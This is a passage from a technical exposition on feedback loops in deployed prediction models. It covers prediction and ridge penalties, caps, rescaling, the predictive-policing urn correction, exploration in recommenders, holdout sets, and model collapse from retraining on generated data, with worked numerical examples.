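When feedback is self-defeating, predictions settle too low under unpenalised retraining, and an ordinary penalty lowers them further. With β = −0.4, the prediction for the one-minute video settles at 0.71 minutes without a penalty and at 0.53 with a penalty of 0.5. The penalty that keeps predictions accurate is still δ = β, which is now negative, so training has to reward large predictions. With δ = −0.4, each new prediction is the observed average divided by 0.6. Starting from zero, the next four predictions are 1.67, 0.56, 1.30 and 0.80 minutes, and later ones settle at one minute.

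This correction pushes each new prediction further from the previous one, which makes the swings larger. When δ = β, the contraction ratio is β/(1 + β), so retraining settles only if β is above −0.5.

| Feedback β | Accurate penalty δ | Contraction ratio | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.25 | Settles at one minute |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.67 | Settles at one minute |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Switches between zero and two minutes |
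| −0.8 | −0.8 | −4 | Diverges |

At β = −0.8, full refitting can settle only if the penalty is above −0.2, which keeps the prediction below 0.63 minutes. Updating the model in small gradient steps of size η avoids this problem. The ratio at δ = β is then 1 − η, so the predictions settle at one minute despite the strong negative feedback. Once β reaches −1, the training objective has no minimum under the accurate penalty, so refitting is impossible.

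When feedback is self-defeating, the uninfluenced outcome may also be the wrong target. Drivers want to know the delay they will actually face, so a navigation app should not correct its forecasts towards the jam that would have formed without it. A hospital, however, needs the uninfluenced risk if it wants to know which patients would return without follow-up care.

Statisticians have also studied negative penalties for reasons unrelated to feedback. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) analyses ridge regression when the training and test data differ. The best penalty is positive when both come from the same source and there are fewer features than samples, but it can be negative when the relationship between features and outcomes differs between them. Self-defeating feedback creates this kind of difference, because the platform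 trains on outcomes that its own predictions have dampened but is trying to predict the undampened ones.

A negative penalty on the weights has a narrower range than one on the predictions. In *A Ridge Too Far*, Kim and Oh (2025) study negative weight penalties as a remedy for models that ordinary ridge regression has shrunk too much. They show that the training problem has a unique solution only if the penalty λ is greater than minus the smallest variance in any direction of the data. Within that range, a negative λ divides the weight along each direction by 1 + λ/v, where v is the variance in that direction, so it enlarges the weights most where the data vary least.

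If two independent inputs have variances of 1 and 10, and β = −0.4, the first input's weight is accurate at λ = −0.4 and the second's at λ = −4. The second value is too low, because λ must stay above −1. At λ = −0.4, the first weight settles at its true value, but the second settles at only 74% of its true value, barely better than the 71% it reaches with no penalty. A prediction penalty of −0.4 brings both weights to their true values.

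### When a penalty preserves rankings

If β is the same for every video, a penalty leaves the videos' order unchanged, just as the inflation does. A platform that only needs a ranking could therefore use δ = 3, even though every prediction would be 60% too low. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking by the stable signal but not the absolute numbers, even when the model's influence is much larger than that signal.

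The argument assumes that the display responds to the size of the predictions. If the platform sorts its videos and shows the top ten, halving every prediction leaves the page unchanged, so the penalty does nothing to weaken the model's influence on visitors.

If β differs between videos, each has its own factor, 1/(1 + δ − β), and their order can change. Suppose video A is worth one minute and has a feedback strength of 1.5, perhaps because its thumbnail attracts clicks whenever the platform features it. Video B is worth two minutes and has a feedback strength of 0.5.

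| Penalty δ | Prediction for A (worth 1 minute) | Prediction for B (worth 2 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.57 |

At δ = 1.5 the prediction for A is exactly right, but B, which is twice as good, gets the same prediction. Only a larger penalty puts B ahead. As δ grows, the difference between the two feedback strengths becomes small compared with 1 + δ, and the ratio of the predictions approaches the ratio of the true values. So a heavy penalty can be best for ranking even though it makes every prediction too low. If the platform has measured β for each video, it could instead set each video's penalty equal to its β, which would make all the predictions right.

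Competition between videos causes a similar distortion. Suppose the two competing videos from the earlier example are worth one and two minutes. A penalty of 1 leads to predictions of zero and two minutes. A penalty of 1.5 leads to predictions of 0.25 and 1.25 minutes, so the gap of one minute is correct but the total is half what it should be. No single penalty δ corrects both, because feedback acts on the total with a strength of 0.5 and on the gap with a strength of 1.5. Hardt's rescaling still works, but the platform has to multiply by a matrix that includes each video's effect on the other.

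### One penalty for many features

Most models combine features that many items share instead of learning a separate prediction for each item, and one penalty has to apply to all the features. Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2026) work out the best ridge penalty for this case in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*.

Consider a linear model of house prices. Some of its features are predictive, such as the size of the house. Others are spurious, meaning that they have no effect on prices but correlate with features that do. The number of bins outside might be one, since large houses tend to have more. Deployment changes how much each feature matters. If the model gives a feature a weight w, its real effect on prices changes by b × w, where b is that feature's feedback strength. For spurious features, the paper writes the feedback strength as c. The outcome is

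price = sum over features of (true weight + feedback strength × deployed weight) × feature + noise

The true weights of spurious features are zero. All the feedback strengths are between −1 and 1, so retraining would settle even without a penalty. The penalty is used only to improve accuracy. Cyffers and colleagues measure the error on uninfluenced data and leave out the part due to noise, which no model could avoid.

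Suppose first that the data are unlimited and the features are uncorrelated with unit variance. Each weight then settles at its true value divided by 1 + λ − b, as each video's prediction did above. If b is the same for every predictive feature, λ = b removes the error. If b varies, the best λ is roughly the average b, and the remaining error is roughly the variance of b. With two equally important features and feedback strengths of 0.1 and 0.3, the unpenalised model's error is 9.8% of the variance in prices that the features explain. A penalty of 0.2 reduces this to 1%. Some error remains because the penalty is too strong for the feature with weaker feedback and too weak for the other.

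When features are correlated or have different variances, the approximate formula is

best λ = (average b) × (harmonic mean of u)

Here u is the part of a predictive feature's variance that the other features cannot explain, and the harmonic mean is one divided by the average of 1/u. The best penalty is still proportional to the average feedback strength. Cyffers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated feedback on real house-price and law-school data. If the average b is negative, so is the best penalty. But their proof that retraining converges requires λ ≥ 0, so the limit of −0.5 for full refitting applies here too.

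Unequal feature variances make a weight penalty less effective, even if feedback is uniform. With b = 0.2 throughout, the unpenalised model inflates every weight by a quarter, and its error is 6.3% of the explained variance. If one feature has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 10, the best ridge penalty only lowers this error to 2.9%. A penalty of 0.2 on the predictions would eliminate it.

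Correlation with spurious features also leaves some error. Suppose each predictive feature has a correlation of 0.8 with a spurious partner, b is again 0.2, and there is no feedback on the spurious features. The formula gives λ = 0.07, which lowers the error from 6.3% to 2.4%. But the formula is accurate only for weak feedback and small penalties. Minimising the exact error gives a λ of about 0.15 and an error of 1.7%. At that penalty, the model gives the predictive feature 89% of its true weight and gives the spurious partner a weight equal to about a fifth of that true weight. Ridge regression splits the weight between the two correlated features because this makes the sum of squared weights smaller.

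When data are unlimited, feedback on spurious features can matter only through this sharing. Without a penalty, their weights are zero, so the feedback has no effect. With a penalty, they get some weight, and positive feedback increases it. The best penalty is therefore slightly lower when spurious features have positive feedback.

### More features than samples

When a model has more features than samples, the data cannot determine every weight. Cyffers and colleagues show that the best penalty then depends on how noisy the outcomes are, and that reinforcing feedback can make the model more accurate.

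Even without a penalty, a model in this situation underestimates the weights on average. If there are twice as many uncorrelated features as samples, its estimate of each weight averages half the true value. As in ordinary ridge regression, noise makes a positive penalty worthwhile, and the penalty shrinks the weights further. In the paper's units, where the features explain a variance of one, the best penalty without feedback equals the noise variance.

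Reinforcing feedback has two opposite effects on this model's error. It makes the predictive features matter more in the training data, so the model learns larger weights that are closer to their true values. But it also enlarges the undetermined part of the outcome, which the model cannot distinguish from noise, and this makes its estimates more erratic.

Cyffers and colleagues give formulas for both effects. For uncorrelated features, twice as many of them as samples, and an average feedback strength of 0.2, the formulas give these values:

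| Noise variance | Best penalty without feedback | Best penalty with feedback | Lowest error without feedback | Lowest error with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.535 | 0.529 |
| 0.49 | 0.490 | 0.477 | 0.705 | 0.693 |

When there is little noise, the starting penalty is small and leaves the estimates sensitive to the undetermined part of the outcome. Feedback makes that part larger, so a higher penalty works better. When there is a lot of noise, the starting penalty is already large enough to remove most of the erratic error, and the main problem is that the weights are much too small. A slightly lower penalty lets feedback raise them more. With twice as many features as samples, the change from raising the penalty to lowering it comes at a noise variance of about 0.32. This threshold approaches one half as the number of features per sample grows.

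At the best penalty, the gain from larger weights outweighs the extra erratic error if there is any noise. Without noise, the two effects cancel. When there is noise, self-defeating feedback makes predictions less accurate, because it shrinks weights that are already too small. Feedback on spurious features changes the error in the same direction as feedback on predictive features, but by much less if the two groups are weakly correlated.

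The improvement disappears if the team tests the model on influenced data. In the high-noise example, feedback then raises the lowest error from 0.705 to 0.776. Feedback has enlarged the real effects of the features, so weights that were already too small fall further short of them. Feedback also raises the best penalty, from 0.49 to about 0.57. Two teams with the same model and the same training data could therefore disagree about whether to raise or lower the penalty because they test on different data.

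These results for scarce data are all approximations for weak feedback. Cyffers and colleagues keep the terms proportional to the feedback strength and drop those proportional to its square. At a strength of 0.2, the square is 0.04 and the predicted improvements are 0.006 and 0.012, so the dropped terms could outweigh the improvements. The error does fall in the paper's simulations at this strength. But the theory assumes that every feedback strength is between −1 and 1, so it doesn't apply to a platform with β = 1.5.

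## Restrictions other than a penalty

A penalty shrinks every prediction, and a team needs an estimate of β to set it well. Some other restrictions don't require that estimate. A team can limit the predictions in a different way, or change which records the model learns from and who sees its predictions.

### Capping the predictions

The simplest restriction is a cap on predictions. Suppose a platform with β = 1.5 and α = 1 never deploys a prediction above ten minutes. It has two videos, worth one and two minutes, and both predictions start at zero.

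| Retraining round | Video worth 1 minute | Video worth 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 8.125 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

From the fifth round on, the predictions stay within bounds but no longer distinguish between the videos. The platform ranked the videos correctly in every earlier round and lost that ranking because it kept retraining.

The logs may still contain the difference in quality. If the videos are long enough, visitors watch the first for 16 minutes and the second for 17. Both get the same promotion, which adds 15 minutes, so the one-minute gap is the difference in quality. A platform that stores the fitted values before capping them can use them to rank the videos for its own purposes, such as deciding which ones to pay for. This relies on feedback being equal for both videos. If β were 1.7 for the weaker video, visitors would watch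 it for 18 minutes and it would look better.

A cap is reasonable as an emergency stop but corrects inflated predictions poorly. It also has no effect when the inflation is moderate. At β = 0.5, the two predictions settle at two and four minutes, twice what they should be, and never reach the ten-minute cap.

### Rescaling the predictions each round

Hardt offers a second way to control strong feedback, which is to rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment. The size is the root mean square, the square root of the average squared prediction. Write z for the rescaled predictions, which always have size one. Each round then consists of two steps:

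f(t+1) = αf\* + βz(t)

z(t+1) = f(t+1) / (size of f(t+1))

Only the proportions between the predictions can now change. Hardt calls these the direction, since one can picture a list of predictions as an arrow, and measures how wrong they are by the angle φ between z and the stable signal f\*, which he also scales to size one. For any α above zero and any β of zero or more, he proves that

tan(φ(t+1)/2) ≤ [β / (α + β)] × tan(φ(t)/2)

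The factor β/(α + β) is always below one, so the direction converges to that of the stable signal however strong the positive feedback is, unless it starts exactly opposite. Rescaling works because the old predictions enter each round at the same size, while the stable signal adds to them every time.

If β = 1.5 and the platform starts with the same two videos' values swapped, it initially predicts twice as much for the weaker one. After one round of rescaled retraining, the better video's prediction is 1.02 times the other's. Over the next four rounds, this ratio rises to 1.41, 1.68, 1.83 and 1.92, approaching the correct value of 2. Without rescaling, the ratio never rises above 1.25, because the initial mistake grows as fast as the signal.

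Convergence is slow when the signal is weak. If β is nine times α, each round multiplies the gap by 0.9, so closing 99% of it takes about 44 rounds.

Rescaling works like a penalty whose strength adjusts automatically. Once the direction has settled, each new fit has size α + β, so the platform divides by α + β every time, just as it would with a penalty of δ = α + β − 1, but without needing to know β. Like a penalty, though, rescaling can fail to rank videos correctly when feedback differs between them. In the earlier example, video A is worth one minute and has β = 1.5, while video B is worth two minutes and has β = 0.5. If the platform rescales to a size of one minute, both predictions settle at one minute, the same tie that a penalty of 1.5 produces. Rescaling to half a minute puts B ahead, because smaller predictions have less influence. Hardt extends his theorem to some kinds of unequal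 feedback, but only where the feedback leaves the direction of the stable signal unchanged, which it doesn't here.

The direction is enough for ranking videos or dividing a budget in proportion to their quality, but not for pricing a house or deciding whether a patient's risk is above 10%. The theorem also excludes negative feedback, which can prevent the ranking from settling. With α = 1 and β = −1.5, a platform that starts with the correct ranking reverses it every round, indefinitely.

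### Correcting the records: the policing urn

In some feedback loops, the predictions affect which data is collected, and reducing them all by the same proportion may not help. If a police department divides its patrols in proportion to predicted crime, halving every prediction doesn't change how the patrols are divided. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proposes correcting the crime records instead.

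They distinguish incidents that officers discover on patrol from incidents that residents report. In their basic model, a single officer covers two areas, and only discovered incidents count. An urn contains balls of two colours, one for each area, and the mix of colours is the department's current estimate of where crime happens. Each day goes as follows:

1. The department draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the area of that colour.
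2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Each area's share of patrols should match its share of crime, but the urn does not achieve this even when the two crime rates are equal. Instead, the share settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the balls at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts from 609 past incidents in one area and 379 in the other, the first area keeps about 62% of the patrols indefinitely.

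When the rates differ at all, one area ends up with every patrol. Suppose officers find crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. If B gets a share p of the patrols, its expected share of new records is

0.11p / [0.11p + 0.10(1 − p)]

This is greater than p for every p between 0 and 1. Half of the patrols produce 52.4% of the records. That share of the records brings 52.4% of the patrols, which then produce 54.8% of the records. The rise stops only at 100%.

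That result describes the long run, which is extremely long when the two rates are nearly equal. If both areas start with the same number of balls, A's count has to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before B gets 90% of the patrols. If B had twice as much crime as A, ninefold growth would be enough. The 10% and 11% example proves that the urn does not correct itself, but it is a poor guide to what a department would see within a few years. Forgetting old records makes the shift towards B faster, because each new record then counts for more.

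Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model on data from Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier study of drug policing. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, removing 1% of the balls at random after each round. Based on estimated drug use, the area with the most incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share rose toward 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

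Their correction is one extra draw. After discovering a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two colours differ. An area that gets 90% of the patrols therefore loses 90% of its discovered incidents, while an area that gets 10% loses only 10%. If A's share of patrols is p, the chance of adding a ball on a given day is

- for A: p × (crime rate in A) × (1 − p)
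- for B: (1 − p) × (crime rate in B) × p

The factor p(1 − p) appears in both, so new records arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. In the Oakland simulations, the urn converged to the correct shares.

With this method, the department discards half of its discovered incidents at an even split, and 82% at a 90–10 split with equal crime rates. It could keep them all by weighting each incident by one divided by the chance that police were there, a standard technique in survey statistics. But then a single incident in an area with a 1% chance of a patrol counts as much as a hundred incidents in an area that officers visit every day, so the estimates become erratic.

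Reported crime weakens the loop, since residents can call from anywhere. For the two Oakland areas, the paper's formula gives these long-run shares without the correction:

| Weight on reported incidents | Share of patrols for the busier area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 100% | 56.7% (correct) |

With equal weights the error is only about three percentage points, but this figure assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere and that patrols don't affect reporting. When a department uses both reported and discovered incidents, Ensign and colleagues apply the filter only to the discovered ones and give full weight to reports from the area that police did not visit.

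The filter changes only the input, so it also works on software the department can't modify. Ensign and colleagues tried it on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial system that assumes each crime raises the chance of more crimes nearby. They retrained it daily on the previous 180 days of incidents and ran each simulation 300 times, with each run covering a year. Without the filter, the predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right shares. With it, they stayed around the right shares but were still very noisy.

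The method requires the department to choose patrols partly at random and know the probabilities. Departments normally use PredPol to send officers to the areas with the highest predictions, and if one area gets every patrol, the filter discards every record and the predictions never update. The method also assumes that officers discover crime equally easily everywhere, because it corrects only for where they patrol. If they find twice as much crime in one of two areas with equal crime, the corrected urn sends that area two thirds of the patrols.

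### Exploration in recommenders

The policing filter needs officers to visit the less promising area now and then. In recommendation, engineers call such choices exploration: the system sometimes shows items that it doesn't expect to do best, in order to learn about them. (A text generator that samples its outputs instead of always giving the likeliest one does something similar.)

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied how far exploration can slow a loop that changes people's tastes. Each recommendation has a lasting effect on the user, unlike in the watch-time example, where visitors respond only to the current model. A user's interest in an item, μ, can be any real number, and the user clicks on the item when it is displayed with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so an interest of zero means a click half of the time. The interest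 rises by a small item-specific amount δ (not the penalty strength here) if the user clicks, and falls by δ if the user ignores the item.

For an item with positive δ, interest above zero tends to rise and interest below zero tends to fall. Jiang and colleagues prove that under conditions like these, interest in an item the system keeps showing goes to plus or minus infinity with probability one. They call this degeneration. Unless the recommender stops showing the item, it can control only how fast degeneration happens.

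They simulated a user and 100 items, of which the system displayed five at each of 5,000 steps, and compared five recommenders. From fastest to slowest degeneration, they were:

- **Optimal oracle:** knows every item's δ and shows the five with the highest.
- **Oracle:** knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the top five.
- **Thompson sampling:** keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws one at random from each range, and shows the items with the highest draws.
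- **UCB (upper confidence bound):** adds a bonus to items it has rarely shown, and tries every new item first.
- **Random:** ignores interests altogether.

Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed its display to about five items. The accurate ones did so fastest because they show what the user already likes. Each click increases the user's interest in the item, which keeps it at the top. The random system shows any given item in 5% of steps, while the oracle shows its top-ranked items in every step, so for the same δ the user's interest in those items changes about 20 times as fast. Improving a model's accuracy can therefore make this kind of loop worse, much as sellers move closer to relying fully on a house-price model when it becomes more accurate.

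The simulated δ ranged from −0.01 to 0.01, and the paper says interest in every item diverges. That can't be right for the negative values, since a click then lowers interest and pulls it back towards zero. The comparison between recommenders doesn't depend on that claim, because the accurate ones eventually concentrate on items with positive δ.

Degeneration sped up when Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the oracle's scores to make it explore. Without noise, the oracle keeps recommending whatever the user liked at the start, whereas noise lets it find items in which the user's interest grows faster. Degeneration slowed down only when they added more noise.

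New items help because the system must keep showing some item forever if the pool is fixed, however large it is, or grows more slowly than the number of displays. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the pool must grow at least in proportion to time. The fastest growth in their simulations was five new items per step, as many as the system displayed. Over the 10,000 steps of the test, this rate prevented degeneration under Thompson sampling, and slower growth was enough for UCB and random display. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate. The plain oracle kept showing items the user already liked, while the optimal one picked the new items in which the user's interest would grow fastest.

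Changes in users' interests may also limit the loop. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) extended the same model in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*. They found that random fluctuations in a user's interest slowed the loop but did not stop it. Occasional resets, such as when a user satisfies an interest and moves on, stopped it even with a fixed pool. If each interest has a 1% chance of resetting per step, and clicks move it by 0.005 on average, their bound on the average interest is about 0.5, which corresponds to a click rate of 62%. Nobody has estimated how often real interests reset, so it is hard to say how much resets limit feedback loops in practice.

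All of these results come from simulated users. Live experiments support the general idea of exploration, though they measure engagement and not changes in taste. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), which used a large short-video platform, describes an immediate loss of engagement when the system recommends content for which its predictions are less certain, followed by a gain as more of the catalogue becomes available to recommend. *PIE* (2023) tested two possible sources of the benefit. Showing exploratory items without learning from them raised strong connections between users and creators by 0.55%. Learning from exploratory data without showing such items made no clear difference, and doing both raised the connections by 3.5%. A more recent field experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), found that feedback from an intervention can help an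 algorithm escape a poor equilibrium and match users with content better in the long run.

### Withholding some predictions

A prediction that nobody sees can't influence anyone. If a property website hides its estimates for a random tenth of homes and trains only on sales of those homes, its predictions will have little influence on its training data. The website also doesn't have to know β or assume that feedback is linear.

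According to Malik and Manzoor, showing an estimate helps the seller of that home but contaminates the sale price as training data. Leaving more homes without an estimate gives the website cleaner data but helps fewer sellers. Each seller would like the website to show their estimate and hide everyone else's, so sellers are unlikely to volunteer to go without one.

Using only sales with hidden estimates need not add much error. In Malik and Manzoor's example with million-dollar homes, chance moves each sale price by about $4,000, and the estimate's true error is about $18,700. If the website averages 100 similar sales for each estimate, using only the ten with hidden estimates raises the contribution of chance from about $400 to $1,300. This adds only about $40 to the true error, which comes mostly from features the model leaves out and from changes in the market. The main drawback is that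 some sellers go without an estimate.

The website has little commercial reason to accept even that drawback. Malik and Manzoor point out that it earns money from advertising, and that a visible estimate with a narrow margin of error attracts visitors. If it also buys and resells homes, it can gain from the loop, since random pricing errors average out over hundreds of deals. Malik and Manzoor are also unsure whether a randomised experiment would work as intended, because buyers and sellers may not believe that an estimate is missing by chance.

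*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes a more formal version for medicine, in which doctors receive risk scores for most patients but not for a hold-out set. Patients in the hold-out set can have all the same treatments. The hospital retrains the model only on these patients, so the model continues to predict the risk under ordinary care without a score. If the hospital picks the set at random, it can also compare the two groups to see whether the scores help.

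*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) examines how large the holdout set should be. A larger set leaves more patients without a score but makes the score more accurate for everyone else. As an invented example, suppose that going without a score causes a patient one unit of harm, and that errors in a score trained on n patients cause each of the others 10/n units. For 100,000 patients, the total harm is about n + 1,000,000/n, which is lowest at n = 1,000, or 1% of patients. With four times as many patients, the best set is only twice as large. Large health systems can therefore collect data unaffected by the score with less harm per patient than small ones, though a doctor who thinks the score would help a particular patient still has a reason to want it.

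Zillow tends to hide a home's estimate when it is far from the listing price, according to *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* The researchers compared each home's average estimate over roughly the twelve weeks before listing with the seller's asking price. Estimates that had been far below or above the asking price were more likely to disappear from the website. The researchers then repeated their simulation of estimates that are 20% too high on average, this time removing any that differed from the listing price by more than 20% of the home's value. The error had a much smaller effect on sale prices, and listing prices returned to normal sooner.

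This safeguard catches obvious errors but can miss those that sellers have already adopted in their listing prices. Sellers follow the estimate so closely that one that is 20% too high ends up only about five points above the listing price, which is too small a gap to trigger the simulated rule. The hidden cases also make poor training data, because they are the homes the model predicts least well. The estimates that remain visible are the ones sellers agree with, so an error rate based only on them would make the model look more accurate than it is.

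### The restrictions compared

The table assumes positive feedback unless it mentions another kind.

| Restriction | What it preserves | What it costs | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on predictions | The ranking if feedback is equal, and accurate values if δ = β | Predictions that are too high or too low if δ is wrong | An estimate of β |
| Cap | Bounded predictions | Differences between items at the cap | A sensible upper limit |
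| Rescaling each round | Proportions between items | Absolute values | Similar feedback for all items; strong negative feedback can reverse the ranking |
| Filtering or reweighting records | Relative rates, such as crime in two areas | Many discarded records, or erratic estimates | Partly random decisions with known probabilities |
| Exploration | Variety, and knowledge of neglected items | Some immediate engagement | Enough randomness and a steady supply of new items |
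| Withholding at random | Uninfluenced data | The benefit of a prediction for those who go without | People who cannot get the prediction another way |
| Hiding suspect predictions | Protection from conspicuous errors | Missed errors that people have already adopted | An independent figure to check against |

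## Models retrained on output they generated

In the loops described so far, a model changes its training data by influencing people. A model that writes text or labels images can also supply training data directly. People post its output online, and a developer later collects it, along with human work, to train the next model. If the new training set contains only the previous model's output, there is no stable signal and the feedback strength β is exactly 1, because the average outcome in the data is whatever the previous model predicted.

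*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines model collapse as the decline in generative models' performance as developers train them on more and more AI-generated data. Common patterns become more common, rare ones disappear, and the outputs grow more alike.

### How sampling error accumulates

A loop with β = 1 would leave the model unchanged if each version learned the previous one's output distribution perfectly, but real models learn from finite samples. Suppose a model uses a certain phrase in 1% of its sentences, and a developer trains the next model on 100 of them. There is a 37% chance that none contains the phrase, and then no later model can learn it. If two sentences contain it, the next model uses it twice as often. Frequencies drift like this until only one possibility is left. Xie and Hu describe this as the end state of a language model in a loop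 without real data, where each possible output's chance of being the one left equals its original probability. Errors also build up because a model can be too simple to represent its data and because training procedures are imperfect.

Suppose each regression model's estimate differs from the previous model's by a random error with variance s². If the developer discards the old data each time, these errors add up, and the Gth model has an expected squared error of G × s². Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, analyse the case where the developer keeps all the old data and adds one batch per round. The Gth batch is then only 1/G of the total, so its error moves the estimate by 1/G as much and adds s²/G² to the expected squared error. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the expected squared error stays below about 1.645 ×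 s², however many rounds there are. Dey and Donoho prove that the π²/6 limit holds for a wide family of statistical models, including logistic regression, when the batches are large.

A developer who discards old data could instead generate a larger batch each time. In *Model Collapse Demystified*, Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024) calculate that if the Gth batch is G times as large as the first, the error after G batches is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/G, which grows slowly but without limit. The table gives each model's error as a multiple of the first model's.

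| Model | Old data discarded | Old data discarded, growing batches | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the old data limits the damage, but the synthetic batches still don't improve accuracy. If all 100 batches had been real, the last model's error would have been one hundredth of the first model's.

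### How repeated penalties erase the signal

A penalty in every round can make this loop worse. With β = 1 and no stable signal, the penalised update becomes

f(t+1) = f(t) / (1 + δ)

A penalty of δ = 0.1 shrinks a prediction by only 9% each round, but 39% of the original prediction is left after ten rounds and less than 1% after fifty, as repeated retraining converges to zero. Dey and Donoho note that Mobahi and colleagues had already described this collapse of repeated ridge fits in 2020.

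An ordinary ridge penalty shrinks the weights most where the data vary least, so it erases some patterns much sooner than others. With λ = 0.1, ten rounds of retraining leave 91% of the original weight where the variance is 10, 39% where it is 1, and 0.1% where it is 0.1.

The penalty stops sampling error from accumulating, because it shrinks old errors along with the signal. Whether this is worthwhile depends on when the developer applies it. Suppose a weight has a true value of 1, and each round of fitting adds a random error with variance 0.04.

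| Penalty | Expected squared error after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| 0.1 in every round | 0.54 |
| 0.1 in the last round only | 0.34 |
| 0.4 in the last round only | 0.29 |

With a penalty of 0.1 in every round, most of the error comes from the shrinkage. A single penalty at the end counteracts the accumulated noise without compounding, and its best value, 0.4, equals the total variance added over ten rounds.

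### The ridge penalty that suits synthetic labels

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe analysed this second arrangement in an early theoretical study of model collapse. Each generator in a chain is fitted by unpenalised least squares to the previous generator's labels plus fresh noise. A developer then trains a ridge model on the last generator's labels and tests it on real labels. The inputs follow the same distribution throughout, so only the labels are synthetic.

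The final model's error is its usual error on real labels plus a term that grows in proportion to the number of generations. With 300 features, 600 samples per generator and a noise variance of 0.04, each generation adds 0.04 to the error. If the features explain a variance of one, then after 25 generations an unpenalised model is no better than one that always predicts zero.

When the features have equal variance and synthetic labels are unlimited, their formula gives the same rule as in the single-weight case: the best λ is the accumulated variance divided by the squared size of the true weights, so it rises in proportion to the number of generations. A developer who mistook the synthetic labels for real ones would use no penalty, because unlimited real labels would leave no sampling error to suppress.

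In many data sets, a few directions vary a lot and most vary little. The standard theory for real data then recommends lowering λ as the data set grows. Dohmatob and colleagues show that with synthetic labels this recommendation can fail badly. If the last generator's labels carry no extra noise, the developer should set λ as though the number of samples were

(samples behind each generator) / (number of generations)

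however many synthetic labels there are. For instance, ten generators fitted to 1,000 samples each provide about as much information as 100 real samples. With 100,000 synthetic labels and the feature structure from one of the paper's simulations, the rule for real data gives a λ of about 0.0001, while the corrected rule gives about 0.025, ignoring constant factors. Under the uncorrected rule, the model's error grows about 2.5-fold with each tenfold increase in synthetic labels, because the shrinking penalty lets it copy ever finer details of the generators' mistakes. In tests on handwritten digits, too, the error stopped falling as the synthetic data set grew.

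The correction is hard to apply to data from the web, where nobody knows how many generations of models led to a text or how much data each model was trained on. It also assumes that every generator had more samples than features. With fewer samples than features, least squares shrinks the weights even without a penalty, and the shrinkage can compound over generations. If each generator has half as many samples as features and draws new inputs, the squared size of the weights halves in every generation, so about 0.1% of it remains after ten. If all the generators use the same inputs, the weights shrink only once.

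### Combining fresh data with a penalty

Fresh real data restore a stable signal. In *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2026) derive how much weight to give the real data in regression with more features than samples. In each round, every input gets a new real label and a synthetic label from the previous model, and the developer fits the next model to a weighted average of the two, with weight r on the real label.

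Without a penalty, the long-run sampling error is

[r² + (1 − r)²] / [r(2 − r)]

times the error from using real labels alone. The numerator is the noise that enters in each round, and the denominator reflects how quickly old errors fade. The best r is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and it cuts the sampling error by 38%. Synthetic labels can help because the previous model summarises earlier real labels that the developer no longer uses. When the developer has only the original real labels and reuses them every round, the best weight on them is 1, since the synthetic labels then contain nothing new except noise.

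When a fraction r of the labels in each retraining round are real and the model generates the rest, a ridge penalty λ does not shrink the weights to zero, but its effect still builds up over the rounds. On average, the model converges to the weights that a single fit to real labels would give with a penalty of λ/r.

| Weight on real labels | Sampling error without a penalty, relative to real labels alone | Effective penalty when λ = 0.1 |
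|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.618 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 0.333 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 1 |

A developer who gives real labels a weight of 10% and chooses the penalty λ as if it applied only once gets ten times the intended penalty. Garg and colleagues prove that, for several common kinds of data, the best weight on real labels, r, is never below one half. The best r is close to 0.618 when λ is tiny and approaches 1 as λ grows, because synthetic labels have already been shrunk in earlier rounds. It is also higher when the outcomes are less noisy. Developers therefore have to choose λ and r together.

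### Mixtures of real and generated text

Hardt applies the stable-signal argument to language models, which assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a share r of each training set is fresh real text and the latest model generated the rest. A model that fits this mixture perfectly has probabilities equal to r times those of real text plus 1 − r times its predecessor's. Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the model and real text by 1 − r. With 10% fresh text, the gap after t rounds is 0.9^t of the initial one. If the first model assigns a word a probability of 50% where real text has 30%, the tenth retrained model assigns it 37%.

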